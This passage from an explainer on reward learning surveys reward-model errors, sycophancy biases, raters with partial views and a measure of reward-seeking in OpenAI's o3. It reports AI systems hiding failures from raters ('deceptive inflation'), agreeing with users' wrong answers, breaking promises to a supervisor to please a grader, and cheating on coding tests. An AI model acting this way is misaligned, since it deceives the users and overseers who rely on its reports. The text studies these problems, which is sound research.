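The reward in the coin experiment was correct, but a reward model, a neural network trained on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs, can itself be wrong. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied such errors in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They knew the true reward for each task and used it to generate 52,326 comparisons between trajectories. They trained a network to predict the comparisons, then trained a robot to maximise the network's score.

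| Task | Network's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The robots were good at maximising the learned reward. In the feeding task, the bad policy scored 277 on the learned reward and the good one scored 124. Most training trajectories brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward moving the spoon further back instead of reducing its distance from the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth, sometimes behind the person's head. The new comparisons didn't reveal the error because they contained few, if any, such trajectories.

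Tien and colleagues then tested which conditions made such errors more likely. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the joints, greatly improved the reaching robot, which had learned to fold its arm and spin. It didn't help the feeding robot, whose network had learned the wrong relationship between the reward and a relevant input, the position of the spoon. Larger networks didn't reliably help either.

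Noise in the comparisons made the robots perform much worse, even when mistakes were more common in comparisons of trajectories with similar value. In theory, such mistakes help to identify a reward, but the theory assumes unlimited comparisons that cover every possible trajectory. Tien and colleagues' comparisons were limited in both number and coverage.

Hiding the food from the reward model cut the feeding robot's success rate from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the robot could feed someone without seeing the food, but the reward model needed to see it to learn what the comparisons were based on.

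### Length, style and flattery

Reward models for chatbots can make the same kind of mistake. To test whether a reward model responds to a superficial feature, researchers can change only that feature in an answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list. The language model then rewrote each answer again without the added feature, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites.

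One study compared the scores of four reward models with the majority view of three people on each pair of responses. The models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of those that tested vagueness or jargon. The models also strongly preferred lists, but so did people, so a strong preference for a style isn't always an error.

The training data showed some of these preferences only weakly. When only one of two answers used jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models turn such slight tendencies into strong ones.

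Better reward models still have these problems. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then at the top of a standard leaderboard. They used only questions on which the model preferred the right answer when the user hadn't suggested one. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. The models also tended to give lower scores to correct answers that began "I'm not entirely sure".

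Some of the newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one, because efforts to remove a preference for long answers had gone too far. Among other tests for similar weaknesses, one in *BiasReducer* (2026) pairs a good but plain answer with a worse one in a more elaborate style.

Writing down what a reward should track doesn't always make the reward track it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model trained on the judgements of a language model that followed the constitution for Claude, Anthropic's AI system. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement, but the reward model still rewarded it. Adding a penalty for sycophancy reduced the influence of the user's stated opinion but did not remove it.

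### Training on answers that differ in one respect

Pairs of answers that differ in one respect can also help to train a reward model. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, present a method called Crome, which doesn't require anyone to list the superficial features in advance:

1. A language model lists the qualities that should matter in an answer, such as accuracy and clarity.
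2. It rewrites an existing answer to make it better or worse in one of these respects, changing as little else as it can. For example, it might replace "Canberra" with "Sydney" in an answer about the capital of Australia. The reward model has to learn to prefer the better version.
3. The researchers also pair the two answers with an unrelated question, such as how to poach an egg. Both answers are now useless, so the reward model has to learn to score them equally, even if one is longer or better written.
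4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on them together with the original comparisons, whose labels came from GPT-4, another language model.

Let $\Delta$ be the first answer's score minus the second's, and let $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ be the predicted probability that the first is the preferred answer. Training minimises the sum of

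$$-\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

for pairs in which the first answer is better, and

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

for ties. The first expression shrinks as the better answer's lead grows. The second is smallest when the scores are equal, at 0.69, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

The third step is needed because a rewrite rarely changes only one thing. If the less accurate answer is also shorter, the reward model could learn to prefer longer answers. Pairing the same two answers with the egg question and labelling them a tie trains the model to give no credit for length alone. But a reward model could get the ties right by learning to recognise irrelevant answers, and still favour long answers when they are relevant, so the method has to be tested.

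With one base model, Crome raised accuracy on a standard benchmark from 81.2% to 87.8%, while an earlier method designed to be robust reached 82.5%. But Crome's accuracy was about 20% lower on versions of the benchmark with different wording or formatting but the same meaning. On the harder chat questions, it did worse than the earlier method in three of six comparisons.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead targeted the five features they had tested. They added a feature such as jargon to answers that people had already rejected, then trained the reward models to keep preferring the other answer. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large drops for vagueness and jargon, but disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

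Even before this training, the reward models favoured flattering answers less often than people did, and afterwards they favoured them even less. The change made them worse measures of what people prefer, but possibly better measures of good advice.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a newer method, which produces a reward model whose average score hardly changes with the length of a solution to a maths problem. Adding misleading flattering phrases to the training data lowered the model's accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on familiar data and 1.1 on unfamiliar data.

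### Shorter but more confident

Correcting for one bias in a reward signal can lead an AI system to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward model and a penalty for long answers. The answers got shorter, as intended, but they also sounded more confident and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence did not rise and accuracy did not fall. The reward model probably gave higher scores to both long and confident answers, so once the penalty offset the reward for length, training pushed the model towards confidence.

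Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction to a learned reward fixes the problem or moves it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward, because the trained system will produce different answers from those in the test. They recommend examining the answers that systems produce after training with the corrected reward, and tracking several biases at once. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it worked.

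Srivastava and colleagues did go beyond a fixed set of answers, using reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to each question. GPT-4, as judge, rated Crome's choice better 45% of the time and an ordinary reward model's choice better 22% of the time, with the rest tied. This is good evidence that Crome chooses better answers overall, but it doesn't show whether those answers were also more confident or more flattering.

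### Raters who see only part of the work

Even a reward model that predicts people's judgements perfectly will be wrong if people can't see what they are judging. AI systems that run commands or search the web do much of their work out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a rater who sees only a record $o$ of what the system did. The rater thinks that each possible trajectory $\tau$ has probability $B(\tau \mid o)$ and judges the record by the total reward $G$ they expect:

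$$G_B(o) = \sum_{\tau} B(\tau \mid o)\, G(\tau)$$

The rater chooses between two records using a softmax rule based on these expected totals, so unlimited comparisons determine every record's expected total up to a constant.

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs software while the rater sees only the log. Suppose a failure with a visible error message is worth −2, a failure with the message hidden is worth −3, and not trying is worth 0. The rater thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt, so values it at −1.5. The assistant then scores higher by hiding its failures, although this makes the real outcome worse. They call this "deceptive inflation".

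Too much suspicion from the rater causes a different problem, which Lang and colleagues call "overjustification". If a successful installation normally leaves an empty log, a suspicious rater may assume the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to print a long log to show that it did the work, even if the user would rather not see one. Lang and colleagues prove that training on the rater's judgements leads to at least one of these problems when each trajectory always produces the same record and the policies that look best to the rater differ from the ones that are best.

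A model of the rater's beliefs can help. Suppose other records show that not trying is worth 0. An observer who knows that the rater thinks the two explanations are equally likely can find the value $x$ of a hidden failure by solving $0.5x + 0.5 \times 0 = -1.5$, which gives $x = -3$. If the observer mistakenly thinks the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 45%, the answer changes only to −3.33, which still shows that hiding errors is bad. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs generally cause only small errors in the inferred totals, as long as correct beliefs would determine those totals up to a constant.

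Sometimes even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs isn't enough to identify the right reward. In the full version of the example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had set error messages to be hidden. The rater's judgements reveal only the average value of the two cases, so a reward that fits every judgement could still strongly favour hiding errors.

In general, the judgements are consistent with any change to the totals that meets two conditions: it averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every record, and it results from changing the rewards of individual states. The second condition can rule out many changes, because the same state occurs in many trajectories, and a change that cancels out in one record may not cancel out in another. In the example with the long log, it rules out every change except a constant.

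Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations. Standard training never produced the best policy, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs did so in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the judgements in that case didn't fully determine the totals. The simulations also supplied the rater's exact beliefs, which nobody knows for real people. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about the features they care about, since nobody has beliefs about every detail of a computer's state.

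### Following the grader

In all the examples since the coin, the reward tracked the wrong thing, such as length or an empty log. An AI system may also pursue good grades for their own sake, even if the grades are accurate. A better reward model would help with the first problem but might not change a system that does whatever it thinks will earn a good grade. Pursuing grades also differs from the coin agent's mistake, which didn't require any idea of a grader.

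*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores or monitors the model's outputs. In an example from OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number. The model noticed stray text indicating that a grader would reward even numbers, and answered "4".

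A model can also act on such beliefs without mentioning them in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs and observed what happened:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one way of writing code and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite. They trained a copy of the model on these documents.
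2. They trained a second copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared the results.

If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a copy's code has feature $f$ when the documents say that the grader wants $f$ and the other party wants the opposite, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The second party is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may assume that users want the same thing, and write code that way for their sake. The researchers used documents instead of telling the model in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved the claim or recognised that it was being tested.

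They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

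The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
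| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both cases, even when that meant being honest against the leadership's wishes. Before it saw any documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the 87% case, so it may already have been acting as if finishing the task was what counted.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually distinguished them, although the model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. For one, the measure was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For the other, it was 15 points,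 compared with 2.

The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks. Models didn't always recall the documents while working, so a low score could mean the method failed. Training on the documents might have changed the models in other ways, and more capable models might notice that someone had planted the beliefs.

The measure doesn't show why a model follows its grader. A model might want approval for its own sake, or only to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal. The results therefore don't settle whether trained agents come to want reward itself, which Turner doubts and Cohen thinks likely for sufficiently advanced agents.

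More varied training may not work as well here as it did for the coin agent. Moving the coin helped because running to the right no longer always earned the reward. But a model that correctly guesses what its grader wants will earn the reward in any training situation, so training would not favour a model that simply does what its developers intended.

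## How can a recovered reward be tested?

The easiest way to test a recovered reward is to check whether it predicts behaviour that wasn't used to infer it. This detects overfitting and behavioural models that don't fit. But every reward in the feasible set passes this test in the original environment, so the test can reject a reward but can't identify the true one.

### Training a new agent

In a simulation, researchers know the true reward, so they can train a new agent on the recovered reward and measure how much true reward it collects. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* and explain how it can mislead. The agent may do badly with a correct reward because the learning algorithm failed, or do well with a wrong one. Suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second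 and B last. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the user's last choice.

Testing a recovered reward on a new agent can reveal errors that don't show up in the score of the agent trained alongside it. In one experiment, an agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal. The experiment used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a learner alongside the reward, with a reward that depended only on the state. The learner scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 of an agent trained on the true reward, but a new agent trained on the finished reward scored −27.3. The reward was probably reasonable along the paths that the first learner took and wrong elsewhere.

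A reward learned from comparisons did much better. New agents trained on it scored −5.57. When the researchers moved the wall and trained agents there, those trained on the learned reward scored −5.04, compared with −6.59 for those trained on the true reward.

### Comparing two rewards directly

A direct comparison needs no training, so it can't confuse a bad reward with a bad learning algorithm. But simply subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work, because potential shaping and scaling change the numbers without changing behaviour. Here are three rewards for the earlier two-state environment, with $\gamma = 0.5$:

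| State and action | 1 for each step in B | 10 for moving to B, −10 for moving back | 1 for every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, move | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, move | 1 | −10 | 1 |

The first two columns differ by a total of 22, and the first and third by only 2. Yet the first two rewards rank all policies in the same order, while the third favours an agent that never stays anywhere.

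Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, standardise the rewards before comparing them:

1. Choose any fixed policy $\pi$, compute its values under the reward, and replace each reward with
$$c(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$
Potential shaping changes both terms by the same amount, so the subtraction removes it. Redistribution has no effect, because $Q^{\pi}$ depends only on the average reward over next states.
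2. Divide the result by its overall size, which removes scale.
3. Measure how far apart the two results are.

The simplest policy to use here is "always stay". Under the first reward, its value is 0 in A and 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 in B. Moving out of A then gets (0 + 0.5 × 2) − 0 = 1, moving out of B gets (1 + 0.5 × 0) − 2 = −1, and staying gets 0 in both states. Under the other two rewards, an agent that always stays earns nothing, so their numbers don't change.

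Dividing by the total size gives 0.5 and −0.5 for the two moves under the first reward, the same under the second, and 0.5 and 0.5 under the third. The distance between the first two is therefore 0, and the distance from the first to the third is 1, out of a maximum of 2. The distance of 1 reflects a loss in performance. An agent trained on the first reward goes to B and stays there. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it earns 0.5 on average under the third reward, while an agent that keeps moving earns 2.

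Gleave and colleagues had proposed an earlier distance, EPIC, which removes shaping without using the transition law. It adjusts each reward to

$$r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m$$

where $m(s)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in $s$ and landing in a random state, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over the states. Shaping that raises the score of $s$ by 1 lowers $r(s,a,s')$ by 1, but it also lowers $m(s)$ by 1, so subtracting $m(s)$ cancels the change. Adding $\gamma\, m(s')$ does the same for $s'$, and the last term removes any constant. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards, the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which lies between 0 and 1. Correlation ignores scale.

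Because EPIC pairs states at random, it needs rewards for impossible transitions, such as staying in A and ending up in B. A learned reward has never had data on these, so its answers may be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Their distance, DARD, uses nearly the same formula but draws the next states from a model of the environment:

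$$r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m_T(s') - m_T(s) - \gamma\, k(s,s')$$

Here $m_T(s)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in $s$ and landing where the model predicts. The last term, $k(s,s')$, is the average reward for going from a state that could follow $s$ to one that could follow $s'$. Only this term can still involve impossible transitions, which are usually close to possible ones.

Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances on rewards learned for a simulated robot arm. An agent trained on the true reward scored 82.4.

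| How the reward was learned | EPIC distance from the true reward | DARD distance | Score of a new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a label for each step | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| From comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC ranks the worse reward as closer to the true reward, while DARD ranks the two correctly. But DARD is unreliable where neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, as when a robot moves only slightly at each step, because it then mostly measures noise.

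### What a small distance guarantees

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total of the true reward under policy $\pi$. Gleave and colleagues prove that if $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the true reward $r$ and $\hat\pi$ the best for the recovered one, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert r \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\lVert r \rVert_2$ is the overall size of the true reward. $K$ measures coverage, and is the largest factor by which either policy makes some transition more often than it occurs in the data used to compute the distance. The bound holds even in a new environment, as long as the data cover what the agents do there.

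Skalse and colleagues object that the size of a reward says little about what is at stake. Shaping can make the numbers huge even if the best and worst policies earn almost the same. Their own bound is relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. If the recovered reward rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U\left(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\right) d_{\text{STARC}}$$

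for some constant $U$. It covers any two policies, which is useful when a learning algorithm doesn't find the best one. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, on the loss in the worst case. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, but only under the transition law used to compute it. EPIC has no such lower bound, and Wulfe and colleagues give no bound on lost reward for DARD.

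Skalse and colleagues also compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with lost reward was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the matching version of STARC. In larger environments, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples, and the results are harder to interpret. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the real distance is 0. The estimated distance between the reward and its exact opposite was 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the shaped version as closer.

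### Rare mistakes that an agent seeks out

A learned reward can be accurate on almost all test data and still produce terrible behaviour, as happened with Tien and colleagues' robots. This is because the test data contain each situation at a fixed frequency, while an agent goes to the situations where the learned reward is highest, including those where it is high by mistake.

A short calculation shows how low the error has to be. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute error of the learned reward on the test data. Suppose that neither $\pi^*$ nor $\hat\pi$ takes any action in any state more than $K$ times as often as it appears in those data. Then the average error that either policy meets is at most $K\varepsilon$ per step. The learned reward can underrate $\pi^*$ by at most $K\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total and overrate $\hat\pi$ by the same amount, so

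$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2K\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

A low enough average error guarantees good behaviour, but how low it must be depends on the rarest situation that an agent could exploit. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it overrates one kind of step by 100, and that this kind makes up one in 10,000 steps in the test data. The average error is only 0.01, but an agent that can repeat this step will do little else. With $K = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the average error would have to be below 0.000005 to guarantee a loss of less than 1. Any nonzero average error, however small, still allows an arbitrarily large mistake on a rare enough step.

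Gleave and colleagues built a reward of this kind for their maze and called it Mirage. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot beyond the wall, well away from the best path to the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's paths, the same as the estimate for the true reward compared with itself. But an agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4. The distance rose to 0.397 on data that mixed the expert's paths with random actions, which revealed the problem because the resulting paths often got round the wall and also strayed from the goal.

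Developers of language models usually limit such exploitation by penalising the trained model for moving away from the original one. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This helps less than one might hope. If the original model gives some bad answer once in 10,000 times, the learned reward overrates it by 10 compared with every other answer, and $\beta$ is 1, then the trained model will give that answer 69% of the time. The average error on the original model's answers is only 0.001.

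### Recovering what a language model was trained on

Language models offer an unusual chance to test these methods, because researchers can train a model on a reward they know and then try to recover it from the model's answers. Solving the last formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term compares the model before and after training. The second is an unknown number for each prompt, much like the unknown value of each state discussed earlier. The reward is similarly ambiguous within an answer. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that when a model learns from demonstrations, the log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) equals a reward plus potential shaping.

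Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Insights from the Inverse*. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, then looked for a reward that separated non-toxic from toxic text by a wide margin. The recovered rewards classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly, slightly better than the true reward did. This is a good result for a toxicity filter, but it also shows that the recovery was inexact, since an exact copy would repeat the true reward's mistakes. For the smaller model, eight recovered rewards performed about equally well but gave quite different values. Some penalised toxic sentences heavily, and others mainly rewarded harmless ones.

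Joselowitz and colleagues then trained new models on recovered rewards. The original training had cut the smaller model's rate of toxic answers from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training on the recovered reward cut it to 6.2%. Both kinds of training brought the larger model's rate to about 22%, but the rate was 23.7% before training, so the recovered reward had only a small reduction to reproduce.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, recover a probability distribution over rewards, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. The average reward in this distribution agreed with the known preference in 75–77% of pairs for toxicity and about 73% for helpfulness. They update the distribution in five rounds, each with new data, and use the distribution's volume to measure the remaining ambiguity. For Llama-3.2-1B, the logarithm of this measure fell from −196 after one round to −897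 after five.

This reduction is smaller than it sounds because it is spread over many weights. If the reward has one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers this model uses to represent a text, the typical weight's range narrowed by only about 16%. A narrower distribution can also be wrong if the true reward isn't a weighted sum of these numbers.

Still, the extra rounds made a practical difference. When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the first-round reward, it learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent answers. This difference could not have been predicted from accuracy, which was 76% with one round and 75% with five.

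Accuracy and distance can even point in opposite directions. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, gave extra weight to comparisons that the recovered reward got wrong or found hard. They measured its distance from the true reward with a simplified form of STARC, which removes only a constant and the scale. These are three of their results for the larger Pythia model:

| Maximum-entropy method | How often it ranks a preferred text above another (AUC) | Distance from the true reward |
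|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on mistakes found with known labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on comparisons with a small or wrong margin | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The recovered reward that classified texts best was further from the true reward than the one recovered by the standard method. A reward can classify nearly every text correctly and still give scores that are the wrong distance from the classification threshold.

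In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) achieved the closest recovery so far in this line of work. They trained Llama-2-7B on each of five known reward models. For each prompt, they then mixed one answer from the trained model with four from the original model, and taught a network to pick out the trained model's answer. They used the network's scores as the recovered reward, which had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true reward and agreed with it on 84–88% of pairs. With GPT-4 as the judge, new models trained on the recovered rewards won 46–49% of comparisons against the models trained on the true rewards, where 50% would mean no difference.

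The last number is weak evidence about the reward. In Beigi and colleagues' own comparison, a method called DPO, which trained a new model directly on the same answers without a separate reward network, won 49.6%, slightly more than the 48.1% for the recovered reward. They acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same policy, and say they need only a reward that explains how training changed the model.

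### When nobody knows the true reward

When the behaviour comes from people, there is no true reward to compare with the recovered one or to use in scoring a new agent. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and looking for clusters, since a reward that several methods produce is more likely to be right. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share assumptions. If they all assume a softmax policy, for example, the same habit may wrongly appear as a preference in all their results.

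An observer can also check whether a method shows uncertainty where it should. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and found that the spread of their recovered rewards distinguished the affected answers well, with an AUC of 0.86–0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The spread was also strongly correlated with how unusual a text was, but this correlation is partly built into the method, because uncertainty about the weights matters more when the features are further from average. The spread also can't reveal an error that all the candidate rewards share.

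People can also test a recovered reward by reading it. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the reward as code, which people can inspect and run. Beigi and colleagues split their recovered reward into features and found some that rewarded stock refusals. Penalising these features and retraining cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, which is good evidence that the features influenced the model. However, the researchers needed examples of the bad behaviour to find these features.

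The strongest remaining test is to predict what someone will do after a deliberate change to their environment, and then make the change. In the earlier example with a wall between A and B, four rewards that fitted the old behaviour predicted that the agent would try to move out of A 80%, 94%, 72% or 50% of the time. Fifty observed choices at A would usually be enough to tell 94% from 72%. A copy of the old policy would predict 80%, so it would fail the test unless that happened to be correct.

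The change must be one for which the candidate rewards lead to different predictions, which rules out adding a known penalty for each move. It is also best to write the predictions down first, because an observer with enough freedom to adjust the behavioural model could make almost any reward fit afterwards.

A failed prediction doesn't prove that the reward is wrong, because the person may not have noticed the change or may not choose in the way the model assumes. A successful prediction doesn't rule out other rewards that would have led to the same one. This kind of change also can't test a preference that never affects what the person does, such as liking sunshine when they can't travel to a sunnier town.
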